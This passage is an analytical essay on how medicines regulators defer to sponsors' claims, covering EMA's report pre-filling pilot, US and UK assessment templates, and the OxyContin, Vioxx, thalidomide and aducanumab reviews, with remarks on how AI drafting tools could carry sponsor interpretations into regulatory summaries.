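Regulators across the European network have so far used AI mainly to search documents, help with routine office work and automate processes, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). They are now preparing to use it for more drafting. In workshops during 2025, national agencies and EMA identified 61 possible uses in four categories: drafting and summarising, validation and quality assurance, information retrieval, and a mixed group of other uses. The network plans a shared collection of tested prompts for drafting and validation, in addition to the general principles for staff in EMA's *Harnessing AI in medicines regulation*.

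EMA has not published the full list of uses or the prompts, so it is unclear how many uses involve the evidence in a submission, where a model could defer to the sponsor, and how many involve tasks without that risk, such as summarising the minutes of a meeting.

Shared prompts could make deference rarer or more widespread. A careful prompt could require the model to name the author of every opinion on cause and to quote the patient's record beside it. Every agency would benefit if the network tested such a prompt thoroughly, but a weakness the testers missed would also reach them all. EMA acknowledges that research on AI tools for regulatory assessment still has gaps, including how to validate the models and audit their use.

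The network's ambitions for AI have continued to grow. EMA reorganised its *Artificial intelligence* web page in November 2026, and the page now lists data analysis to inform decisions about medicines among the activities for which regulators are developing and introducing tools.

There is little official detail on agencies outside the EU and the United States. EMA reports that an international committee of regulators discussed a chatbot for first contacts about clinical trial applications and an AI-assisted tool for reviewing the quality of generic drugs. It does not name the agencies involved or say whether the generic-drug tool uses a language model.

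### The pre-filling pilot

EMA began its pilot because assessors spent a lot of time copying facts from submissions into their day 80 reports. New templates put facts and judgement in separate sections, so someone else could fill in the factual ones, and between 2023 and 2025 the agency asked sponsors to do this. Assessors still wrote the evaluation and could change or rewrite the sponsor's text as they saw fit, as Day (2026) told industry representatives in *Focus group on submission predictability*.

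The agency approached 36 companies. It began with cancer drugs, because their makers were more likely to know a similar American scheme, and avoided small companies because taking part meant extra work. Eleven companies took part, four with drugs for cancer, four for heart or metabolic disease, two for neurological disease and one for an infectious disease. Of the other 25, twelve postponed their submissions, two withdrew after their main trial failed, three never replied and eight declined for other reasons, such as a lack of staff or a complicated file. The sample therefore consists of volunteers, whose files were probably simpler than average.

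All 11 sponsors filled in parts of the clinical report and of the non-clinical report, which covers laboratory and animal studies. The last three also filled in the quality report, on the drug's composition and manufacture.

Sponsors found the work slow, and it came just as they were finishing their submissions. They had already shaped their study reports and summaries when the invitation arrived. Most reused text from the overviews in their submissions with little reworking, so their interpretation ended up in sections meant for facts.

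Assessors complained of too much interpretative or promotional text and in several cases removed large amounts of what sponsors had added. They also had to rebuild safety sections that sponsors had based on the wrong dataset, and add missing details about the outcomes measured in trials. The European Medicines Agency gives no examples or count of the promotional wording, so outsiders cannot judge how misleading it was or whether assessors caught all of it.

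### How much of the sponsors' text remained

The agency compared the pre-filled reports with the versions that assessors finished by day 80, and counted the words in passages that matched exactly.

| Report and section | Median match | Middle half of reports | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (3 reports) | 99% | n/a | 83–100% |
| Non-clinical: pharmacology | 84% | 68–98% | 28–100% |
| Non-clinical: how the body handles the drug | 74% | 31–100% | 23–100% |
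| Non-clinical: toxicology | 70% | 44–93% | 29–99% |
| Clinical pharmacology | 66% | 36–100% | 9–100% |
| Clinical efficacy | 74% | 54–99% | 22–99% |
| Clinical safety | 64% | 51–98% | 38–100% |

(The agency's summary gives 24 percent as the minimum for toxicology, while its detailed results give 29.)

The medians don't show how much assessors' editing varied between products. In the clinical report on the first product, 99.5 percent of the words matched, in 49 unbroken passages averaging more than 1,000 words, so assessors left page after page unchanged. On the sixth product, 43 percent matched, in 627 passages of about 30 words, which means assessors changed something every sentence or two.

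It is unclear what the figures are percentages of. In its summary, the agency describes them as the share of the sponsors' text that assessors kept, but in its tables it compares the matching words with a "total" and does not specify whose words the total counts. The two percentages can differ widely. If a sponsor supplies 2,000 words on safety, and the assessors keep 640 of them and add 360 of their own, the kept words are 32 percent of the sponsor's text but 64 percent of the finished section.

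The results for day 120 add to the doubt. Assessors write the combined day 120 report themselves, mostly by copying from the day 80 reports. Sponsors pre-fill none of it, so its match percentages must be shares of its own word count. The median match for clinical safety was 83.5 percent, compared with 64 percent at day 80. Assessors can hardly have restored that many of the sponsors' sentences after removing them, so the two percentages probably measure different things. One heading describes a comparison with the sponsors' drafts, and another describes a comparison with the assessors' finished reports. On any of these readings, much of the sponsors' text reached the finished day 80 reports.

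### Retained text and scrutiny

An assessor can keep a sponsor's sentence without deferring to the sponsor. There are few good ways to write that 1,000 patients took 20 milligrams a day, and an assessor who has checked the sentence has no reason to rephrase it. This probably explains the 99 percent match in the quality reports, which consist largely of specifications and test results. Assessors outside the pilot also copy from submissions, but the agency did not measure how much, so there is no figure for ordinary reports to compare with the pilot's.

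Exact matching also does not measure meaning. If an assessor inserts "not" into a 30-word sentence, almost all the words still match even though the claim has reversed. Some of the lower match for clinical safety may come from the sections that assessors rebuilt because of wrong datasets, rather than from tougher review of safety claims.

The pilot's data on questions are a better, though still rough, measure of scrutiny. The agency had hoped that letting assessors send sponsors simple technical questions early would reduce the number of formal ones at day 120. Assessors sent early questions for only four products, generally two or three per product. Those four received an average of 68 formal clinical questions, compared with 56 for the other seven, but the counts varied so much that the difference means little. Both sides still liked the early questions, because assessors could keep working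 instead of waiting months for an answer.

In the agency's counts, assessors who kept more of the sponsor's text did not tend to ask fewer formal questions. Across all 11 products, the correlation between the match in the clinical report and the number of clinical questions is about −0.05, which is practically zero. The first product, with a 99.5 percent match, received 73 clinical questions, more than the average of 60.5, while the seventh, with a 93 percent match, received 46. Eleven products are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and a list of questions can be long because a file is messy. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that assessors who left the factual text alone had stopped thinking about it, since one would expect less critical assessors to ask fewer questions.

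### Tables without text

The pilot did not show that pre-filling saved time overall, although the agency relied on assessors' impressions and did not measure their hours. Most assessors thought the pre-filled text had saved them no time, because they had to verify it, complete it and remove the interpretation. All of them said the pre-filled tables had saved time. The agency therefore recommended asking sponsors for tables but not text in the clinical and non-clinical reports. It also proposed at least five more pilots for quality reports and a regular option to ask early questions.

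Three EMA committees endorsed the recommendations. In May 2026, EMA's *Revamp of marketing authorisation assessment templates* still presented them as matters for future consideration. In slides from June, Day proposes that the agency systematically ask companies for the data tables as Word files when they submit an application.

Sponsors can slant a table less easily than a paragraph, but a table still reflects their choices, such as which term to count a swollen ankle under. An assessor who receives a finished table may have less reason to check the underlying records than one who has to build the table. Some companies said that with more notice they could have generated the tables directly from their databases, which would at least avoid copying errors.

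### The American and British versions

EMA modelled its pilot partly on the Assessment Aid, a voluntary document that sponsors of cancer drugs can submit to the FDA. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency asks sponsors to pre-fill its own template, the *Clinical Assessment Report*. The schemes differ in how they treat the sponsor's opinion.

| Scheme | Place for the sponsor's interpretation | What the reviewer does |
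|---|---|---|
| European pilot | None, but sponsors put it in the factual sections | Edits or deletes it |
| US Assessment Aid | A separate section, "The Applicant's Position" | Writes the FDA's assessment after it |
| UK template | None, and the instructions rule out bias and promotion | Leaves the factual text unchanged and objects in a comment box |

The FDA's *Assessment Aid* is meant to present concise data, followed by the sponsor's interpretation and then the FDA's own assessment. It should be no longer than 100 pages for a new drug, and its statements should refer to the relevant study reports and datasets. Sponsors should avoid promotional language here too, but they can argue their case in the interpretation section. That may be one reason why the FDA's cancer reviewers gave EMA such positive feedback on the scheme, while European assessors spent time deleting arguments from sections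 meant for facts.

The American format also has a weakness, because the sponsor has some control over which questions come up if the FDA's assessment mainly answers the sponsor's position. The agency tries to counter this by asking its reviewers for additional findings and for analyses the sponsor may have omitted. The scheme is still in use, and according to the FDA's *2025 OCE Annual Report*, the cancer centre is also redirecting its AI programme towards regulatory review.

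The British instructions address the main problem in EMA's pilot. Sponsors may not simply copy and paste from the submission and should write brief summaries that balance positive and negative findings. But an assessor who disagrees with the presentation may not alter it. If a sponsor wrote that other medicines "account for" three liver injuries, the sentence would stay in the factual section and the assessor's objection would appear in a box below. Human readers can see both, but a search tool that splits the report into passages might retrieve the sentence without the box, and a model could then repeat the company's claim as though the regulator had made it. Such a tool could also separate the heading "The Applicant's Position" in the American document from the text under it.

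### From pasted text to AI drafts

A model that fills in the same templates would probably draw on the same overviews as the sponsors did, so its input would contain the same interpretative wording. Some sponsors now also use AI to help write their submissions. The overlap in source material is the strongest link between the pilot and AI assistants, but it only establishes what the input would be. A model with good instructions might leave out promotional phrases that a busy company pasted in, and could check claims against the study reports. The pilot cannot show how often models would do either.

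Deference could be harder to notice in an AI draft than in one written by a company. Assessors in the pilot knew that a company had written the text, so they had reason to distrust it. If the regulator's own tool produced the draft, they might read it as a neutral summary, even where the tool had taken its account from the sponsor. Models also paraphrase, so a draft could completely reword the sponsor's explanation for a liver injury without changing the explanation. EMA's word-matching method would then find almost no company text, even if the paragraph gave only the company's view.

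In the pilot, checking used up the time that assessors were expected to save, and junior assessors spent longer on it than senior ones. AI drafts might be quicker to check properly, but only if each statement linked to the patient data and not just to the sponsor's overview.

EMA could test this with material it already holds. A model could draft the factual sections for the same 11 products. Assessors could then mark every interpretative statement in both versions and trace it to the data, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. This would measure how much unsupported company opinion each set of drafts contains, which word counts cannot do.

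## OxyContin and Vioxx: company explanations that entered the regulator's account

The European pilot measured how much company wording stays in an assessment report, but not what happens when that wording is wrong. Two American drugs offer some evidence. OxyContin, a painkiller, went on sale in 1996 with a sentence about abuse on its label that no study of the drug supported. Vioxx, an arthritis drug, stayed on the market for more than four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks, while its maker attributed the difference to the comparison drug. Neither review involved AI assistants, but the records show the kind of text one would have had to summarise.

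### A belief on OxyContin's label

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, so patients can take it every twelve hours. Its maker, Purdue, applied for approval on 28 December 1994 with studies showing that the tablet was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six hours. The FDA approved it on 12 December 1995. The label included a statement that delayed absorption, as OxyContin provides it, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (the likelihood that people will misuse it).

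Purdue had no clinical study showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. The company conceded this in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia, signed when it pleaded guilty to misbranding in 2007. Purdue's application to the FDA had not claimed such an advantage. The FDA's medical reviewer found the drug equivalent to ordinary oxycodone, with no worse side effects, and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim", but the label still implied that OxyContin had an advantage.

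The belief had some basis. In a statement to reporters, Purdue Pharma (2017) listed published research suggesting that people who misuse drugs prefer fast-acting ones. In one trial it listed, slow-release alprazolam, a sedative, appealed less than the ordinary kind. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's office of new drugs, told the Senate in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.* (2002) that the agency had also relied on the record of MS Contin, Purdue's slow-release morphine, which doctors had prescribed for years without significant reports of abuse.

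But none of this research tested OxyContin, and the argument holds only while the tablet stays whole, because crushing it releases the full dose at once. The FDA knew this in 1995, and the approved label warned that injecting a crushed tablet could kill. According to Jenkins, the agency did not anticipate that crushing would become widespread. The Rural Blog (2018), summarising another journalist's work on court files, reports that Purdue had rejected an FDA toxicologist's 1993 call to test the addiction potential of crushed pills. If that is right, someone at the agency saw the need for this test two years before approval.

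### Who wrote the sentence

Court records show roughly when the sentence appeared, but not whose idea it was. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) reports that a draft label from December 1994 does not contain it. In early 1995, Purdue held focus groups with about 40 doctors, some of whom saw the drug's abuse potential as its biggest drawback. The sentence then appeared among the tracked changes in a draft Purdue returned to the FDA in August.

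Purdue maintains that the FDA suggested the sentence and that the focus groups had no influence on it. Robert Reder, the Purdue executive who negotiated the label, testified that he believed the agency had added it on its own initiative. In another deposition, he acknowledged writing the words "delayed absorption" in a draft, probably while on the phone with the FDA. Curtis Wright, who led the agency's review, testified that he did not remember who wrote the sentence. The timing is suggestive but does not establish where the sentence came from.

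Accounts of Wright's conduct need similar care. Purdue agreed in its plea that the FDA had completed internal medical reviews of the safety and efficacy summaries "with PURDUE's assistance", but the agreed statement does not explain the phrase. Marketplace reports that Wright took a job at Purdue two years after leaving the agency. Kolodny (2020) writes in *How FDA Failures Contributed to the Opioid Crisis* that both principal reviewers went to work at Purdue. Kolodny is an expert witness against opioid makers. A later job also does not show that anyone promised it during the review.

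The most serious claim, that Wright invited Purdue officials to a hotel room to help draft the FDA's response, remains an allegation. An opinion article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cites a 2006 Justice Department memo, according to which investigators had evidence of this. Purdue's 2007 guilty plea concerned its marketing, so it did not establish whether this happened.

### From the label to the sales pitch

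Purdue's supervisors told sales representatives to use the sentence. Some representatives then told doctors that it meant OxyContin caused no "buzz", had less addiction potential and could help "weed out" addicts. The company's own study had shown that a person could extract about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet by crushing it, stirring it into water and drawing the liquid through cotton, according to *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia.

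FDA staff did catch a related claim in December 1995, when the agency's advertising office told Purdue that any graph comparing blood levels of OxyContin and ordinary oxycodone should show both. Purdue dropped the line about "fewer peaks and valleys". Three years later, a pharmacist working for the company taught its district sales managers much the same claim, using a graph that did not show the actual trial data.

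OxyContin's sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in 2000, according to Brillient Corporation's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), which the FDA commissioned. In July 2001 the agency and Purdue removed the label's sentence saying that delayed absorption was believed to reduce abuse liability, and added a boxed warning, the FDA's strongest kind. The new *OxyContin CII (Oxycodone HCl Controlled-Release) Tablets Package Insert* described the drug's abuse liability as similar to morphine's. Purdue and three executives later agreed to pay a total of about $634.5 million.

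### What an assistant could have flagged in 1995

An AI assistant asked to tidy the draft label in August 1995 would probably have kept the sentence, because it is grammatical and cautious, and pharmacologists of the time would have found it plausible. The sentence also leaves out who held the belief. Shortening it to "slow release reduces abuse" in a summary would have turned a hypothesis about drugs in general into a finding about OxyContin.

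An independent assistant could have asked for the study behind the sentence and reported that the application contained none. It could also have compared the sentence with the label's own warning about crushing and proposed wording limited to whole tablets. Purdue added a similar limit in November 2000, "when used properly for the management of pain", but its representatives kept making the same claims, so more careful wording might not have restrained them. Deleting the sentence would at least have denied them an official text to cite.

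The assistant could not have predicted the epidemic from the file. The strongest OxyContin tablet in 1995 contained 40 mg. The Rural Blog's statement that a crushed tablet delivered 16 times the dose of a typical 10 mg Percocet, another oxycodone pill, fits the 160 mg tablet, which the FDA approved only in 2000. MS Contin's record was also real evidence, though it came from a different opioid.

A report that Purdue sent the FDA in January 1997 would have been a harder test for an AI assistant. It covered a study of OxyContin in osteoarthritis in which patients took planned breaks from the drug. Purdue wrote that no investigator had reported "withdrawal syndrome" during the breaks, but that 28 patients (26 percent) had symptoms in those periods, most often nervousness, insomnia, nausea, pain, anxiety, depression and diarrhoea. A deferential assistant would repeat the statement about the syndrome,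 while an independent one would point out that many of these symptoms are typical of opioid withdrawal and ask for the patients' records. The independent assistant should also mention that some symptoms might have reflected returning pain, as a British affiliate of Purdue suggested in 1999. The affiliate still listed eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms and considered it safer to over-report the problem.

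The journal article on this study, which Purdue staff helped write, appeared in March 2000 without that list. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* (2026) reports that the journal refused a request this summer to retract the article because it had seen no evidence of fabrication. One surviving co-author first supported the request and then withdrew his support, calling the article accurate. Other researchers have cited the article 247 times. An assistant that searches published research could still retrieve the company's version, with no notice pointing to the court record that contradicts it.

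### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain with less damage to the stomach than older drugs cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999. The agency's original review had already cited a need for more cardiovascular studies, according to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Questioned In Original NDA, Review Docs Show* (2004).

Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to prove the benefit for the stomach. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000. The investigators randomly assigned 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen, an older painkiller, twice a day. They followed them for a median of nine months. The trial excluded patients taking aspirin for their hearts. Fewer patients had serious stomach and bowel problems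 on rofecoxib (56) than on naproxen (121), as Merck had hoped.

Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen. The article gave rates of 0.4 percent and 0.1 percent, which correspond to 17 patients and 4. The FDA counted 20 and 4, because Merck had told it about three more heart attacks that occurred after the article's cut-off date for heart events. There were 45 serious clotting events, such as strokes and heart attacks, on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen.

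Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Naproxen stops platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, from sticking together, much as aspirin does. Rofecoxib does not have this effect, but it suppresses prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots, so it might have caused heart attacks itself. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, its results could not distinguish between these explanations.

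The numbers did put a strain on Merck's account. The two groups were almost equal in size, so if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 1 − 4/20, or 80 percent, of heart attacks. In the Physicians' Health Study of American doctors, published in 1989, aspirin had prevented 44 percent. Chance could account for part of the gap, because 24 heart attacks are few. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the fivefold ratio is

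exp(ln 5 ± 1.96 × √(1/20 + 1/4)),

or about 1.7 to 15. Naproxen would then have had to prevent between 41 and 93 percent of heart attacks. A drug as protective as aspirin at its best could just about have produced the result.

Merck had other supporting evidence. In a pooled analysis of the company's rofecoxib trials, published in *Circulation* in 2001, Konstam and colleagues, some of them Merck employees, found more clotting events on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but no more than on placebo or other painkillers. Many of those trials were shorter than would be ideal or used lower doses than VIGOR, so they were poorly suited to detecting a risk that might depend on duration or dose.

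A second reassuring argument was that the heart attacks were concentrated in patients who should have been taking aspirin. Bombardier and colleagues wrote that these patients made up 4 percent of the trial but 38 percent of the heart attacks, and that the difference between the treatment groups was not significant among the other patients. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, also linked the fivefold increase in heart attacks to patients who needed aspirin. The three heart attacks missing from the article all occurred in patients who did not need aspirin, which made it harder to argue that the risk was confined to the small group who did.

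### What the FDA's reviewers wrote, and what followed

Merck presented its case to an FDA advisory committee in February 2001. In the company's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), the pages on how painkillers affect platelets come before the main analysis of clotting events in VIGOR, and a further section on naproxen's effect comes after it. Someone reading in order would see the explanation before the result.

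The FDA's reviewers did not accept the naproxen explanation as established. Shari Targum, a medical officer who reviewed the heart data that month, noted that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported it. She added that heart results were better with naproxen whatever the cause, and argued that a label describing VIGOR should report them, including among its warnings. The advisory committee also wanted doctors to know about the heart results. In September 2001 the agency sent Merck a warning letter about promotion that played down the heart attacks and presented the naproxen explanation without making clear that it was hypothetical.

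The Vioxx failure therefore came mainly after approval. Reviewers recognised the problem, but the agency acted slowly. Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR findings in June 2000, and the label did not change until 11 April 2002. Until 2007 the agency had to negotiate label changes because it could not order them. The new label gave the heart attack figures under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings", and described the significance of the findings as unknown. Merck kept promoting the drug in the meantime. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) examines the year from August 2000, in which the company marketed Vioxx aggressively, published VIGOR and sought permission to sell the drug for rheumatoid arthritis.

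Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib) on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps. Clotting events occurred in 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Naproxen could not explain that difference, because the comparison was with placebo. According to a 2005 FDA memorandum, trials of related drugs had since shown a raised risk against placebo as well. In 2013 an international collaboration pooled trials of these painkillers and found no clear effect of naproxen on heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths, which occurred at 0.93 times the rate on placebo.

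An assistant summarising Merck's briefing in early 2001 might have written that the heart attack rates were "consistent with the protective effect of naproxen". The phrase is literally defensible, but it implies that the effect was known. A better assistant would have given the count of 20 to 4, set out both explanations and calculated how protective naproxen would have to be to account for the difference. It could also have suggested an early look at heart events in the polyp trial, which was already enrolling patients. It should not have said that Vioxx caused heart attacks, because the evidence then available did not prove it.

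Targum's memo already contains much of this, so an AI assistant would have added little to the review. It might have helped during the 14 months of label negotiations that followed by continuing to raise the unresolved question. It could also have done harm. If someone had asked it for a short briefing for senior officials, and it had drawn more on Merck's long document than on Targum's shorter memo, the officials would have read Merck's explanation without Targum's objection.

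### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey's handling of thalidomide is the best-known case of a reviewer who did not defer. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative, already popular in Europe, in the United States. The FDA gave Kelsey, who had joined a month earlier, what looked like an easy file. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the agency objected.

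Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, objected that the safety evidence was incomplete. Much of the clinical material consisted of doctors' favourable impressions. The drug also did not put laboratory animals to sleep as it did people, so the animals might not have absorbed enough of it for toxicity tests to be informative. Each time Kelsey declared the application incomplete, the review period started again. The company called and visited repeatedly, and complained to her superiors.

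In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after months on thalidomide. The company described the effect as rare and reversible. Kelsey asked for data, and by May she also wanted evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because she thought a drug that damaged adults' nerves might harm a fetus. The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide that November, after doctors connected it with severe limb defects. The drug had injured some 10,000 children worldwide. Richardson-Merrell abandoned its application in March 1962. By then it had distributed samples to more than 1,000 American doctors.

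Kelsey did not foresee the limb defects. Her refusal to approve thalidomide would have been reasonable even if the drug had turned out to be harmless, because the company had not supplied evidence that it was safe. The same standard applies to the sentence on OxyContin's label. No study supported it, and that was a reason to leave it out whether or not anyone could foresee how people would misuse the drug.

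A modern assistant might have found the British letter within days of its publication on 31 December 1960, weeks before Kelsey saw it. If asked instead to summarise the application, it could have reported long and satisfactory use in Europe, as the company had written and perhaps believed. Kelsey's success also depended on her persistence under pressure, which a search tool does not provide.

### Approvals just before a deadline

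Three famous drugs cannot show how often reviewers accept weak explanations. Researchers have looked for a broader pattern in the timing of approvals. Since 1992, companies have paid the FDA fees to review their drugs, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. If rushed reviewers are more likely to accept doubtful claims, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more problems later.

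In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that approvals clustered just before deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
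|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3–27.8 |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 | 1.2–20.5 |
| Company discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5–7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs are withdrawn. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10 percent for drugs approved near the deadline, but the interval would range from under 3 percent to 36 percent.

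Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, who worked at the FDA, disputed the result in the same journal later that year. They objected to errors in the data on individual drugs and found no significant link when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter's group corrected its data and maintained that the link held. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter and three other colleagues, used a larger dataset and again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

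A separate team, Downing and colleagues (2017), found a smaller effect. They followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Seventy-one had at least one withdrawal, new boxed warning or FDA safety communication. These events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. Only three drugs were withdrawn, so the finding mostly concerns warnings.

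Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that speed alone is not the problem. Reviewers may approve straightforward applications early and debate difficult ones until the deadline. If so, a drug's difficulty would explain both its late approval and its later warning, and extra time might not have helped. None of these studies recorded whether a reviewer had accepted an unsupported explanation, so they cannot measure deference directly.

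OxyContin and Vioxx both fit the pattern. The FDA approved OxyContin 16 days before the twelve-month deadline it then set for standard reviews, and Vioxx within days of its six-month priority deadline. But the doubt about Vioxx was already in the FDA's review when the agency approved it, and another month of reading would not have produced the VIGOR results, which arrived a year later. The OxyContin sentence had been in the draft label since August, four months before approval, and to check it, reviewers only had to request the study behind it.

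## Aducanumab: an approval against the statistical review

FDA staff spent a year helping Biogen explain why one of the two main trials of its Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab (Aduhelm), had failed. The agency's statisticians rejected the explanation, and outside advisers largely agreed with them, but the FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway. In the Vioxx case, by contrast, Merck worked out its own explanation for the heart attacks, and the FDA's reviewers doubted it. AI assistants played no part in the aducanumab review, but the file contained a detailed objection that a summary could easily have left out.

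### Two identical trials with different results

Aducanumab is an antibody, given as a monthly infusion, that clears plaques of the protein amyloid beta from the brain. These plaques are a hallmark of Alzheimer's disease, and many researchers think they help cause it. Biogen ran two identically designed trials, Study 301 and Study 302, in people with early symptoms and plaques visible on a brain scan. Both compared a low and a high dose with placebo over 18 months. The main outcome was a score from 0 to 18 that rises as memory and daily functioning get worse.

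An interim analysis, based on data up to December 2018 from about half the patients, predicted that both trials would fail, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019. The trials had kept collecting data until then, and with the extra results Study 302 looked positive. Patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points, or 22 percent, less than those on placebo (p = 0.012, meaning that a gap this large would be rare if the drug did nothing). In Study 301 the high-dose group did slightly worse than the placebo group (p = 0.83).

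Biogen attributed the difference between the two trials' results to dose. Carriers of a gene variant called APOE ε4 are more prone to brain swelling and bleeding on the drug, so at first they received less of it. Biogen later changed the protocol to allow them the full 10 mg per kilogram. By then, Study 301 had enrolled more of its patients than Study 302 had, so fewer carriers in Study 301 received a long course at the full dose. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* reports that the patients in Study 301 who received the most drug responded much like those in Study 302. The FDA's neurology reviewers also pointed to a few patients in the high-dose group of Study 301 whose disease had progressed unusually fast.

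The dose explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparisons chosen after the results were known. Randomisation makes the high-dose and placebo groups alike at the start, but it does not ensure that patients who managed many full doses in a row were comparable to the placebo group, since they may have been healthier to begin with.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on explaining Study 301 away. Each p-value corresponds to a z-score, the distance of the result from zero in standard errors. If the two trials count equally, the combined score is

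z = (2.51 − 0.21) / √2 ≈ 1.6,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. Together, the trials lean towards a benefit but miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

### A year of joint analysis

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neurology reviewers, discussed the stopped trials with Biogen's head of research at a conference. At a formal meeting in June, the agency and the company agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. Biogen kept the minutes of the working meetings and emailed them to the FDA. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) found records of only five meetings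 from that year in the official file.

The FDA told Fortune (2022) that interacting frequently with companies is the agency's job. Its internal review of May 2021, which the House committees published in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), concluded that the extent of the collaboration was unusual but reasonable, given the need for treatments and the puzzling data. The reviewers had begun with five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work. But Dunn already thought that Study 302 might be "a home run". The House committees objected that the FDA had agreed to collaborate before anyone had done the analyses needed to support that hope. Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, wanted the FDA to assign each application to staff who had not worked with its sponsor.

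The FDA's statisticians at first took part in the working meetings on aducanumab. In September 2019 Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, told colleagues from the statistics office, at a meeting the neurology team did not attend, that the evidence fell short of the legal standard. Around October, when the work turned to explaining Study 301, the neurologists stopped inviting the statisticians to the working meetings. That month, nine months before Biogen completed its application, the agency told the company that the evidence pointed towards full approval.

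The statisticians said that after Biogen applied, Dunn told them to focus on Study 302 and said they did not have to review Study 301. They reviewed both. A statistician who followed the suggestion could have written an accurate report on a positive trial, and checking it against the data would have revealed no false statements.

### The joint briefing document

Before an advisory committee meets, the FDA and the sponsor normally write separate briefing documents, but for aducanumab they wrote one together. The agency's cancer office had done this nine times, but its staff said in the internal review that they would hesitate to do so when reviewers disagreed.

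The arrangement let Biogen see the FDA's replies to its arguments in advance and made it unclear who had written what. Agency staff had drafted one paragraph for the FDA's response, but on 9 October 2020 the FDA asked Biogen to move it into the company's section, and the final document included the change. An AI assistant that identified authors by the headings would attribute that paragraph to Biogen. It might then report that the FDA had independently agreed with the company, when agency staff had written both the paragraph and the FDA's reply.

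The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. Massie's review became the last appendix, which began on page 246 of more than 300 and was listed in the table of contents only as "Appendix 2". The internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the FDA's reviewers were so divided. Fatigue would not keep a language model from reaching page 246, but its search step could still miss the appendix among the many pages of argument that the drug worked.

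### The statistician's objections

Massie argued that Biogen's dose explanation did not fit the data from Study 302. Among patients who enrolled after the protocol change, the low dose slowed decline more than the high dose. Patients without the gene variant received the full dose throughout, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. Both results were the opposite of what would be expected if more drug meant more benefit. The neurology reviewers replied that the low dose had performed similarly in both trials, and that patients in Study 301 with sustained full doses had done about as well as those in Study 302.

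Massie also suggested that Study 302 might have looked positive because its placebo group declined faster after the protocol change. The neurology reviewers answered that this decline was still within the range the trial's planners had expected.

Massie and the FDA's clinical pharmacologists disagreed most about whether plaque removal was linked to slower decline. Across groups of patients, those on doses that removed more amyloid tended to decline more slowly. But among individual patients in Study 302, Massie found little or no link between plaque loss and the rate of decline. The pharmacologists replied that individual measurements can hide a relationship that exists across a population, as happens with some drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm. The disagreement became crucial when the FDA later based its approval on plaque removal.

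### Four questions for the advisory committee

The committee met on 6 November 2020 and took the four votes below. The wording is abridged from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020), and the counts are from HHS OIG. Study 103 was an earlier, smaller trial designed mainly to test safety.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed "independently and without regard for Study 301", is Study 302 "strong evidence that supports the effectiveness" of the drug? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
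| Does Study 103 "provide supportive evidence of the effectiveness of aducanumab"? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there "strong evidence of a pharmacodynamic effect" on the disease, such as plaque removal? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
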